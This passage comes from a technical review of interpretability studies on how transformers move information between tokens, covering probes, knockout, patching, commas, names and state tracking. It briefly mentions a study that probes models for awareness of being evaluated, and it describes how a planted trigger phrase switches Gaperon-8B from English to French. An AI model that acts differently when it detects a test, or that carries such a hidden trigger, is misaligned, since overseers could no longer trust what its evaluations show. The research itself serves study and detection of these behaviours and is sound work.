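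Averaging over positions also makes information easier to detect when it is spread thinly, and can make it harder to detect when it is concentrated at one position. The model from the false relay shows the size of both effects. Suppose each of $n$ positions carries a copy of the label with strength $s$ and independent unit noise. The average has signal $s$ and noise $1/\sqrt n$, so accuracy rises from $\Phi(s)$ to $\Phi(s\sqrt n)$. With 100 positions and $s=0.1$, a probe at any one position scores 54%, and a probe on the average scores 84%. If instead only one position carries the label, with strength 3, a probe there scores 99.9%, but averaging reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to $3/\sqrt{100}=0.3$ and accuracy falls to 62%.

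The best probe design depends on the data. In EleutherAI's tests on two small Gemma models, averaging over tokens generally worked better than using only the last token on one collection of datasets, and worse on another. So the ranking of the probes may reflect where each task's information lies.

The control is a mask that limits which positions the probe can use. Tenney and colleagues let their probe pool only over the words it had to label, so any information it had about the rest of the sentence had to come from the model. Running the same probe with windows of different widths would show how much of a result depends on pooling. The vectors inside the window may still hold information from the whole text, because masking the probe does not restrict the model. Only a mask on the model's own attention can exclude that information.

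Leung's negation probe also averages over the prompt. Averaging the embeddings cannot produce the combined label, so the rise to 100% still shows that the model did the combining. But the average doesn't show whether the model did this at the adjective, at the end of the prompt or at several positions.

### What a single read-out position misses

Most layer-wise probes avoid pooling by reading one position, usually the last. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) probes six models for whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. In five of them, the signal at the last token is strongest in the middle or late layers. In Nemotron3-49B, it appears only in the first few layers, after which the probe stays near chance. The model could be discarding the information early, or it could equally well be keeping it at other tokens, so the researchers also report an average over all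 tokens for this model.

A probe has to be retrained when it is moved to another position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that probes did worse when the researchers applied a direction fitted at the last token to every token. They point out that this shows only that the direction does not transfer. The vectors at earlier tokens have different averages and spreads, and a direction fitted there might have done better. A researcher who reuses one probe along the text could mistake this mismatch for a signal that fades with distance from the read-out position.

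The remedy is to train a separate probe for every position and layer, with the label shuffle within each position as its control. This takes a lot of compute, and it can still miss information that the model has spread thinly across positions. In the averaging example, each of the 100 positions scores 54%, which is only two and a half standard errors above chance with 1,000 test sentences. A grid of 100 positions and 32 layers has 3,200 cells, and about 20 would score that high by chance, so a researcher who corrects for the number of tests would dismiss all the real traces. A single attention head that averages over those positions could still recover the label 84% of the time.

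## Whether commas, names and other tokens act as relays in longer text

Interventions avoid many of the problems with probes, and in words split into several tokens they revealed relays across a few of those tokens. Longer text has more places where a model could store information, such as the last token of a name, a comma, or the word in a question that specifies what to look for.

### Facts at the last token of a name

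In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". They used a 48-layer GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and the 28-layer GPT-J-6B. For each model, they kept about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

The first experiment used attention knockout to block the final position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the sentence lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore takes in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject.

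By that time, the vector at the subject's last token holds much more information about the subject than its name. The group multiplied this vector by the matrix that normally produces next-token probabilities and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", these include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Leaving out common words, they measured what share of the 50 appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at the subject's first token or at the token after the subject. Switching off ten consecutive feedforward blocks in the early layers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off ten attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

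The final position then extracts one fact from this collection. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 sentences, the correct answer ranked first in the vocabulary in the output of at least one attention block at the final position. At the subject's last token, it ranked only about 1,000th on average. Extraction depends on the earlier build-up. It fell by up to 50% when the group gave the attention blocks the subject's vectors from early layers.

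This is strong evidence that models store information at an intermediate token and read it later, but only part of this process is a relay. "Apple" appears nowhere in the text, so the feedforward blocks must supply it from the model's weights. The model only has to move the first half of the name from "Beats" to "Music", as in detokenization.

It is also somewhat unclear how much depends on the subject's last token alone. Blocking the final position from reading only that token lowered the extraction rate from 68.2% to 37.7%, and blocking it from reading the whole subject lowered the rate to 30.2%, so the last token accounts for about 80% of the subject's effect. But the rate also falls when something other than the subject is blocked: it dropped to 39.4% when the final position could not read itself. Geva and colleagues also warn that knockout does not account for information that leaked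 to other positions in earlier layers. If "owned" had picked up information about Beats Music, blocking the subject would not have removed it.

A planted trigger phrase provides similar evidence over a slightly longer stretch of text. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer language model, trained it to switch from English to French after three Latin words (nine tokens). Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that the model gathers information about the phrase at the phrase's last token in layers 3 to 7. The order of tokens within each word matters, but five of the six possible word orders triggered the switch at least 96% of the time. They infer that the model first assembles each word and then combines the words, which would take two hops. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not patch the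 ends of the first two words.

Their study also shows how a probe can miss stored information that matters. From about layer 17 to layer 26, probes for French classified the last token's vector as English, although corrupting that vector in any layer prevented the switch. (The corruption harmed the model's other abilities as well.)

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

A comma is a clearer test of relaying than a name, because a comma has no sentiment of its own. If a model stores positive or negative sentiment at a comma, that sentiment must have come from other tokens.

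In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) first studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They identified nine attention heads that are mostly responsible for the completion. Some copy sentiment from "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the second "movie". Others move information from all three words to the final position. The final position therefore receives sentiment both directly and by relay through the second "movie".

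They then gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, short stories about two people. In one story, John hates parties and Mary loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to say whether John feels "excited" or "nervous". Several attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the phrase itself.

To test how much information the commas supply, Tigges and colleagues replaced the values at the commas with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They held all attention weights fixed, since the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the altered commas. They measured the difference between the scores (logits) of the two possible answers.

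| Values swapped | Change in the difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases and their commas | −75% |
| Phrases without their commas | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas carry about as much of the usable signal as all the words of the phrases together. The two partial effects add up to the joint effect, so neither route seems to have compensated for the loss of the other. But holding the attention weights fixed makes compensation less likely and also excludes any influence the commas have on where later heads attend.

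The group next put irrelevant sentences after each preference, which now ended in a full stop, and divided the effect of swapping the full stops by the effect of swapping the phrases. This ratio rose from 0.29 with no filler to 0.63 with 10 tokens of filler, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. A full stop is only one token closer to the end of the story than the phrase before it, so a preference for nearby tokens cannot explain the rise. The ratio may have risen because late heads find a full stop more easily than one particular word among many. It is unclear from the ratio alone whether the full stops' effect grew or the phrases' effect shrank.

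Tigges and colleagues tested the role of commas in natural text using film reviews that each contained at least one comma and that Pythia 2.8B had correctly classified as positive or negative. They found a direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment and removed it in every layer. Removing it at all tokens lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a drop nearly half as large. Removing random directions at all tokens changed the results by less than 1%.

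The "nearly half" figure depends on the measure. Removing sentiment at the commas reduced the logit difference by 18%, compared with 71% when it was removed at all tokens, so by this measure the commas account for only about a quarter of the effect. Either share is large for a punctuation mark, especially because the researchers did not select reviews whose commas follow an opinion.

A task that a pretrained model solves with relays may not require them. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic name puzzle in which the answer is the name that does not repeat, so "John Mary John" should be followed by "Mary". In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the first head moved information to the repeated name, and the second head used it from there. A one-layer model with two heads,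 which cannot relay anything, also solved the puzzle perfectly. GPT-2 small solves the full-sentence version with a circuit that moves information in several hops. Adhikari suggests that large models have more complicated circuits because they have to handle many tasks at once. The toy models were trained on all 60 possible puzzles, so their success is only weak evidence about how models handle names in ordinary text.

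### A pointer from the question to the answer

The most detailed evidence for a relay beyond the single word comes from a model that processes images as well as text. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model had to produce the letter at the colon. The model's language network has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each and receives the image as 576 tokens before the question.

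Each experiment paired two runs with different images and questions. The researchers chose the letters so that the model's answer after a patch would show what the patch carried. If it carried the other run's letter, the model would answer with that letter. If it carried only a pointer to a panel, the model would answer with the letter in that panel of its own image.

They found three steps. At the word "star", which they call the shape token, 16 "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21 compare the word with the image and identify which panel contains the star. At the colon, 16 "relay heads", mostly in layers 19 to 23, copy this information from the question. Other heads at the colon then use it to read the letter directly from the image. Here the shape token is the intermediate position, and the relay heads make the second hop. As in the induction circuit, the relayed information determines where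 a later head reads.

When the researchers replaced the values that the relay heads read from the earlier text with those from the other run, the model answered with the letter in that run's panel in 87.5% of cases. Replacing only the values at the shape token had this effect in 47.3% of cases, only those at the question mark after it in 9.9%, and only those at any other single token in at most 0.2%. When they blocked the relay heads from reading the text, only 7.8% of answers stayed correct, compared with 99.8% after blocking the same number of random heads from the same layers. A model that had lost the pointer and guessed among the four letters would be right about a quarter of the time, so the block probably removed more than the pointer, perhaps some of the instruction.

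In a stricter test of the link between the two hops, the researchers changed only the output of the binding heads at the shape token, and let only the relay heads of an otherwise unaltered run read the result. The answer moved to the other panel in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the change at the shape token but gave the relay heads the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. Both results come from 500 pairs of runs that the researchers had not used to select the heads. They found the same three types of heads in versions of the model with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

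Information from the shape token reaches the colon both directly and through the seven tokens between them, which are the question mark, some formatting and the word "Answer". Blocking the colon from reading the shape token left 99.7% of answers correct. Blocking the seven tokens from reading the shape token left 90.6% correct. Blocking both routes left 25.3%, about the rate of guessing. Either route is almost sufficient alone, so blocking only one understates how much information it can carry.

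Gandikota and colleagues also asked for lists, such as the letters inside all the stars. The comma after each letter holds a marker of the list's progress along the strip. When the researchers copied a comma's vector from layer 20 into the colon of a run that had no output yet, the model started its list after the marked panel in 98.4% of cases. The comma is a weaker candidate for a relay than the letter before it, because the model has to predict the next letter at the comma. The letter's position holds a record of the panel it came from, and when the researchers blocked the comma from reading that position, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8% of cases.

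### Relays over long distances

Whether a model relays information depends on how many hops the information makes, and whether it reads locally depends on how long each hop is. Hops in the same relay can differ greatly in length. In the image experiment, the shape token reads image tokens between 14 and 589 positions back, and the colon reads the shape token from 8 positions away. In the stories with filler, the hop from "hates" to the full stop covers a few tokens, while the hop from the full stop to the end covers dozens.

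A storage token can therefore be far from the place where the model uses it, and a model can relay a lot of information without attending mostly to neighbouring tokens. A previous-token head attends as locally as possible, but it performs only a direct read if nothing uses its output later.

The argument about fading applies only to long chains of short hops. If one hop is a full-attention read, two hops are enough to cross a text of any length. None of these studies found a long chain in which each comma or name passes information to the next.

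### Function words as a chain

Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether function tokens relay information in a chain in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They counted articles, ten common prepositions and punctuation marks as function tokens. If each one supports the context around it over a limited distance, closely spaced function tokens could carry information across a clause. Their six experiments used small models, mainly GPT-2 (124M parameters), OPT-1.3B, and Llama 3.2 1B and 3B.

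The first experiment measured how average attention weight falls with distance. Between 5 and 80 tokens back, it fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in Llama 3.2 1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya point out that some decline is unavoidable because each head's weights sum to one.

In the second, they replaced all function tokens of one type before a target word with newlines and measured how far the target's probability fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of content words. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions lowered the probability more than the control did at 16 of 21 distances, but in Llama 3.2 1B it did so at none. Replacing punctuation lowered the probability more than the control did at only one distance in Llama 3.2 1B and at none in GPT-2 or OPT-1.3B.

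The punctuation experiment was a poor test of whether the model stores information at commas, although its result seems to contradict the findings on sentiment. The model could store the same information at newlines, which also separate parts of a text. The control was also hard to match, because content words carry information that no later token can replace. Average effects differed by up to a factor of two between repeated runs.

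The third experiment added commas. One strategy approximated clause boundaries by putting a comma between any two adjacent content words, though this rule would also split "steel bridge". Other strategies filled gaps between function tokens or added a comma every 10 or 20 tokens. The boundary strategy worked best in all models, most clearly when the context reached 40 to 80 tokens back. At 80 tokens, the probability of the target word in GPT-2 fell by 0.007 with added commas and by 0.029 with random content words in random places.

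So in GPT-2 the commas helped only by comparison with random words. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, they did improve on the original text. With 50 tokens of context, they moved the target word up an average of 3,294 places in the model's ranking, compared with 280 for random words. A gain that large means the target words started thousands of places down, so the commas mostly reordered words to which the model gave very low probability. The random words were also inserted at different positions from the commas, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the comma from the effect of its position.

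In their fourth experiment, Dangal and Shakya measured how much ordinary English text lies within reach of a function token. Each of the three types covers 83 to 89% of positions, and together they cover 96 to 98%. These figures assume a reach of 25 to 60 tokens, derived from the second experiment, in which two of the three types had shown little specific effect. The results show that function tokens are frequent enough to form a chain, but not that any model uses one.

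The fifth experiment, the main causal test, added a bonus $\delta$ to the attention score of every function token before the softmax, in every head and layer. With $\delta=2$, attention to function tokens reportedly rose by 16 to 24%. If relaying were limited by how much attention these tokens receive, the models should have made better use of context. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at short distances but got slightly worse at long ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, by up to 5 points, but that result comes from two random seeds.

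According to Dangal and Shakya, the result differs from the comma experiment because an added comma is a new position, where every layer can gather information from the context. The bonus only makes other tokens attend more to positions whose content is already fixed. On this account, what a function token's vector contains matters much more than the total attention the token receives. This fits the finding that a comma's value vectors carry sentiment.

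The explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives it only limited support. The bonus applied in all layers and at all positions, so it also changed what the function tokens gathered instead of keeping their content fixed. It favoured every function token equally, while a useful head has to select the right one. A model that depends heavily on one comma might gain nothing when dozens of irrelevant ones get the same bonus.

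How far attention shifted is also uncertain. Dangal and Shakya verified the change only at a distance of 5 tokens, although the null results at 40 to 90 tokens matter most. A bonus of 2 multiplies a function token's weight relative to other tokens by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. For the total to rise by only a fifth, function tokens would already need to hold roughly 80% of the attention. The starting value they give for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, is also the first experiment's average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may not have isolated function tokens.

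The sixth experiment tested whether models whose attention falls off faster are worse at retrieving facts. Each text contained four similar facts about people with invented names. The model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Correct name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
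| GPT-2 | 92% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that the fall in attention does not predict retrieval, and that the difference between Llama and OPT runs opposite to such a prediction. Their figures show the reverse, with the best retrieval in the model with the smallest fall and the worst in the model with the largest. A comparison of three models that also differ in size, depth and training data neither establishes nor refutes a connection. The experiments on values give a stronger argument against treating attention weight as a measure of importance, because changing a comma's content while holding its attention fixed changed the answer.

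### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model can use information at an intermediate token even if training never led it to store anything there for later. At the comma in "John hates parties," the model has to predict how the sentence continues, and a negative attitude makes "and avoids them" more likely than "and enjoys them". The comma might hold sentiment for that reason alone, and heads further on could have learned to read what was already there.

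In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named two ways that computation at one position could help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that does not help with the next token but will help later. With breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token are also the ones needed at later positions. Both can produce relays, but only in pre-caching has the model learned to compute something specifically for later use.

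To tell them apart, the group changed how models learn. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at every position. All positions share the same weights, but the total adjustment splits into parts. If $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights that position $i$ uses and $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

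The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j>i$ change what a position computes to improve later predictions, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues train without the $j>i$ terms and call this myopic training. A later position can still learn to use information from earlier ones, but its errors no longer affect what the earlier ones compute.

They first showed that transformers can pre-cache, using an artificial task. Each position receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. The answer is $x_n$ when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ therefore helps only at later positions. An ordinary two-layer model computed it anyway, and a linear probe could read it after the first layer. This happened even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that about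 90% of the stored values were never needed. The ordinary models reached normalised losses between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

On natural language, however, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model with no access to earlier tokens reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The group also trained a model to optimise only its own next prediction while reading an ordinary model's vectors at earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens reduces the ordinary model's accuracy on the next token very little.

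The small gap between 3.28 and 3.40 is evidence against much pre-caching in a small model, but not against relaying, because the myopic model may relay just as much through breadcrumbs. For example, a previous-token head performs the first hop of the induction circuit. Knowing the token before B helps to predict what follows B, so this hop is immediately useful, whether or not an induction head later uses its output.

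In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training reduced performance more as model size grew. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. However, they started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so part of the reduction could come from having to unlearn stored features in a short run. All their natural-language training used sequences of 64 tokens, so it didn't test storage over the distances in a long document.

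*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing, and separates it from pre-caching. Because all positions use the same weights, a computation that helps at one position will also run at others where it has no immediate use. To test for this, the researchers combine myopic training with separate weights for the positions before and after a chosen point in the text.

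*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that predicting the next token conflicts with holding information for later ones, and proposes a separate slot for the prediction. Control models with the same inserted tokens and extra computation, but without the separation, performed worse at every scale. This suggests that storing information for later does make prediction worse, though only by about 0.02 nats in the smallest GPT-2.

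The relays at commas and names fit breadcrumbs well, since sentiment helps to predict the words after a comma and facts about Iron Man help to predict the words after his name. The pointer at the shape token is harder to explain that way, because the next token is a question mark wherever the star is, and knowing the star's panel does not help to predict it. That makes pre-caching more likely, but circuit sharing could also account for the pointer. When Qwen3-VL-8B writes a list, it uses largely the same binding heads, and the location of the letter it has just written helps it decide at once whether to add a comma or stop.

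## What layer-wise probe curves have shown

Interventions have revealed relays inside words, at commas and in questions about images, but only at positions researchers chose to test. Layer-wise probes can cover every position and every layer, so they could reveal a relay nobody was looking for, but only if a relay and a direct read produce different probe curves.

### What each route predicts

In a text of random tokens, no token helps predict its neighbours. If a researcher trains a probe at every position and layer to identify the token $d$ positions back, the probe succeeds as soon as that information has reached that position.

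If every layer copies information only from the position just before, the information advances one position per layer and becomes decodable at layer $d$. After $L$ layers, each position holds information from up to $L$ tokens back. The reach grows much faster if each layer doubles its offset, so that layer 1 copies from one position back, layer 2 from two and layer 3 from four. After $L$ layers it is

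$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{L-1}=2^L-1$$

With 12 layers, this comes to 4,095 tokens instead of 12. If a head reads the source directly, probe accuracy jumps at that head's layer, whatever the distance. The table shows the layer at which each route delivers the token, assuming the direct-read head is in layer 3.

| Tokens back to the source | One-step relay | Doubling relay | Hops in the doubling relay | Direct read |
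|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the doubling relay, information from a token $d$ positions back takes as many hops as there are ones in the binary form of $d$. Tokens one, two and four positions back therefore arrive in a single hop, and the others need an intermediate position. The doubling relay and the direct read predict the same layer for tokens four to seven positions back, so a study must also probe shorter distances to distinguish them.

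Real curves are less tidy. If direct reads strengthen gradually, the point where accuracy crosses a threshold can also move forward one token per layer, as in the false-relay example. The same can happen if heads in deeper layers reach further back. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues constructed a transformer of this kind in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023). It calculates how likely each stretch of a sentence is to form a phrase. Layer $l$ handles the stretches whose last word comes $l$ words after the first, and each position attends only to positions exactly $l$ words away. Information advances one word per layer, as in a one-step relay, but it crosses each distance in a single hop.

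Zhao and colleagues set their transformer's weights by design, so it shows what is possible but not what models learn. It also needs about 50 layers for a 25-word sentence. BERT has 12, so it can't process sentences of ordinary length this way.

### Single items, pairs and analogies

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) used probes to test the common belief that early layers of language models process small pieces of text and deeper layers combine them. The main model was Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. For very short texts, Bogdan saved the residual stream at every layer, along with what the attention and feedforward blocks added to it. Bogdan then used linear classifiers or regressions to predict a property of the text, usually from the vector at the last item the text names.

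| Example text | What the probe predicts | Layers with the best results |
|---|---|---|
| "An apple" | 20 properties of 300 objects, such as being edible | 2–7 |
| "In a {scene}, an {object}" | How likely people think the object is in that scene (342 pairs) | around 11 |
| "A church and organ" | Whether the two items are related (60 pairs, in both orders) | 8–12 |
| "A leaf and a deer" | Whether the animal would eat the food | around 10 |
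| "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | Whether the analogy is valid (50 analogies) | 10–15 |

The probes had to generalise in different ways. For scenes, Bogdan kept all pairs with the same object on the same side of the train/test split, so the test objects were new to the probe. For food, the probe was trained on herbivores and tested on carnivores, or the reverse.

We can learn little about movement between tokens from the early peak for single items, because the probe reads the item's own position. The embedding already identifies a one-token word, but the word's properties became easier to decode over the next few layers. Bogdan suggests that the early layers may be reassembling words that the tokenizer has split, which would fit the results of the word-assembly probe in Llama 2-7B. Feedforward blocks could also make a property easier to decode without using information from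 any other token.

The later peak for relations is consistent with both a relay through neighbouring tokens and a direct read, since either would bring information from the first item to the second. In a text as short as "A church and organ", an attention head can easily read "church" directly, but comparing the two items may then take further layers. The peak's position therefore reflects both the layers needed to move the information and the layers needed to compute something from it.

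The analogies help to separate these a little. Bogdan made invalid versions by swapping the second and fourth items, as in "Like a seed and a chicken, an egg and a tree". A probe at the second item can recognise an invalid version from the first pair alone, and a probe at the fourth item can do so from the second pair alone. The probe at the fourth item peaked slightly later, even though the items in each pair are about equally far apart, so distance to the nearest useful word can't explain the delay. The model may be comparing the two pairs, or the longer context may slow down the calculation in some other way.

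In a harder set of invalid analogies, Bogdan swapped the third and fourth items, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Both pairs are still related, so the probe needs information about how the pairs compare. The probe for this version also peaked slightly later than the probe for the relation between two items. The delay from pairs to analogies was smaller than the delay from single items to pairs, although the analogies span much more text. With a one-step relay, the delay from pairs to analogies should be the larger one if distance were the main cause.

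### A hundred words of filler

Bogdan then added about 100 words of filler after the item, pair or analogy and moved the probe to the last word, "explore". The filler was the same in every text, apart from small grammatical changes at its start, so a probe at "explore" could succeed only if attention had brought information from the opening sentence. Accuracy stayed well above chance, but the peaks moved into deeper layers. Filler placed before the opening sentence instead hardly changed accuracy, so text length alone did not cause the shift.

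This rules out a chain of one-token hops as the only route, because such a chain can carry information at most 28 tokens in 28 layers. Relays with longer hops remain possible. For example, a relay whose hops double in length at each layer could cross 127 tokens in seven layers.

Relaying and a direct read both predict the shift into deeper layers, so the shift alone can't distinguish them. The relation between "church" and "organ" is easiest to decode at "organ" in layers 8 to 12. An attention head at "explore" can read that relation only after the model has computed it, so the head must be in a later layer. If the head reads the two words separately instead, comparing them at "explore" takes extra layers. In both cases the peak moves deeper without any intermediate token taking part.

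Bogdan used filler of only one length. Testing several lengths would help to distinguish a direct read from a relay with short hops. With a direct read, the information should appear at roughly the same layer after 50, 100 or 200 words of filler, whereas with a relay it should appear at a later layer each time.

The experiment shows that deep layers hold quite specific information about distant text, such as whether two particular words are related. Bogdan points out that this is compression, not necessarily abstraction. A later token could read this information from "explore", but the probe doesn't test that.

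### Two peaks and alternating layers in a larger model

In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, probe accuracy on relations and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16, fell, and rose again in layers 25 to 33. This pattern appeared in all four relation and analogy experiments and was clearest in the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks. The same two peaks appeared in Qwen 2.5 72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters.

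Neither a relay nor a direct read predicts two peaks by itself. During the dip between the peaks, probes became better at decoding the opening sentence from the end of the filler, and in the residual stream this signal was strongest around layer 35. Bogdan offers two speculative explanations. The model may first build local meanings and then feed them into a second process that covers the whole text, or it may use information from the whole text to update the local meanings. The model may still have the information during the dip, since a block's output contains only what that layer adds.

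Bogdan also found that accuracy on the attention outputs zigzags from one layer to the next, especially between layers 40 and 70. Bogdan measured this by correlating each layer-to-layer change in accuracy with the following change. The average correlation was −0.33, so a fall tended to follow a rise. For changes two to four layers apart, the correlation was close to zero.

Bogdan reads this as coordination between adjacent layers, but independent variation would produce the same numbers. If each layer's accuracy is a smooth trend plus an independent deviation $\varepsilon_l$ with variance $\sigma^2$, adjacent changes share one deviation with opposite signs. Ignoring the trend, their correlation is

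$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_{l+1}-\varepsilon_l,\;\varepsilon_{l+2}-\varepsilon_{l+1})}{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_{l+1}-\varepsilon_l)}=\frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}=-\frac12$$

and the correlation between changes further apart is zero. The trend pulls the first value towards zero, so −0.33 is unsurprising. The 3-billion-parameter model had an even stronger zigzag of −0.41, although the study's summary presents the effect as unique to the large one.

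The stronger evidence is that probe curves from different experiments tended to rise and fall at the same layers, with an average correlation of 0.31 in the large model and 0.06 in the small one. Some attention layers in the large model thus seem to add more of this information than their neighbours do, whatever the text. These specialised layers are consistent with particular heads reading the information directly, but they could equally well be steps in a relay, and they don't have to coordinate with the layers next to them.

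### State tracking with known algorithms

Probe curves are easier to interpret when researchers know which algorithms could solve the task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to read a list of permutations, each rearranging three or five objects, and predict the order of the objects after every step. They mainly used Pythia 160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on ordinary text, and sequences of 100 permutations.

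The task avoids the gradual build-up behind the false-relay example. If the permutations are random, even a model that has used all but one of them can't predict the final order better than chance. A probe for the order therefore stays at chance until information about all of them has arrived.

Li and colleagues worked out what several algorithms would look like to a probe:

- **Sequential.** Each position takes the finished order from the position before it and applies its own permutation. With $T$ permutations, a probe at layer $l$ is right for a share $l/T$ of the positions.
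- **Associative.** Each layer joins two neighbouring blocks of permutations into one of twice the length. The share is $2^l/T$ until it reaches 100%.
- **Parallel.** A fixed number of layers solves sequences of any length, so accuracy rises to 100% at the same depth for all of them.

The associative algorithm works because permutations can be grouped in any way, as long as their order stays the same. If $h_{t,l}$ is what position $t$ holds after layer $l$, the update is

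$$h_{t,l}=h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\;h_{t,\,l-1}$$

where the product means applying one block of permutations after the other. This is the doubling relay, except that each position also combines what it receives with what it already has. With 100 permutations, it solves 16% of the positions after four layers and all of them after seven. The sequential algorithm would have solved 4% and 7%.

The measured curves resembled those expected from the associative algorithm. Probe accuracy for the order rose roughly exponentially with depth. When the researchers trained probes on sequences of 5 to 100 permutations, the sequence length a layer could handle also grew exponentially with depth.

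Some models added a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps and is much easier to track than the full order. In these models, a probe could decode the parity of the whole sequence from about layer 2, while the rest of the order still emerged through doubling. With three objects, each parity leaves three possible orders, and at this stage the probe gave the right one a probability of about one third. Two properties of the same sequence can therefore have quite different curves in the same model, one like a direct read and one like a relay.

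Patching experiments supported the relay explanation. Li and colleagues changed the first permutation of a sequence, then restored the original activations at the first $t$ positions after a chosen layer. To recover the original prediction, they had to restore longer prefixes in deeper layers, and the necessary length grew roughly exponentially with depth. If the final position had read the first permutation directly, restoring only the first permutation's position would have been enough in every layer up to the read. Information about the first permutation had therefore moved to later positions, and the final prediction depended on it there.

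In another test, they deleted the activation at one position at a time. Every position mattered in the early layers, but the important positions were increasingly far apart in deeper layers. Attention maps of models without the shortcut showed a similar tree, with longer hops in later layers, though it also contained redundant connections.

These results are strong evidence that transformers can learn relays with growing hops. Li and colleagues warn that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an algorithm. Their finding against a sequential algorithm is limited, because a 12-layer model could process only 12 of the 100 permutations that way. Finding no parallel solution in the models is more informative for three objects, where one is known to exist. The task favours relays, because the answer depends on every permutation in the list and is not contained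 in any single token.

### Phrases built from smaller phrases

Language also contains information that no single token holds, such as the type of a phrase. Two studies trained models on artificial languages in which hidden symbols generate the text, so the researchers knew the correct phrase structure of every sequence.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) used a language in which each symbol expands into two others. After five rounds, one symbol becomes a sequence of 32 tokens, with 31 hidden symbols above them. The researchers trained a five-layer transformer to predict the tokens and then mapped what each position encoded at every layer.

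Cagnetta and Acevedo avoided ordinary probes for this map because a hidden symbol correlates with the tokens it generates. A linear probe could recover 11 to 23% of a symbol's variance wherever the vectors encoded the two symbols below it, even if the model had never computed that symbol. Only 32 different texts are possible at the first position and 256 at the second, both fewer than the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so a probe could read almost anything there even from a random layer. They instead predicted the activation from all 63 symbols and tokens at once, and credited each symbol only with the part of the activation that the others couldn't account for.

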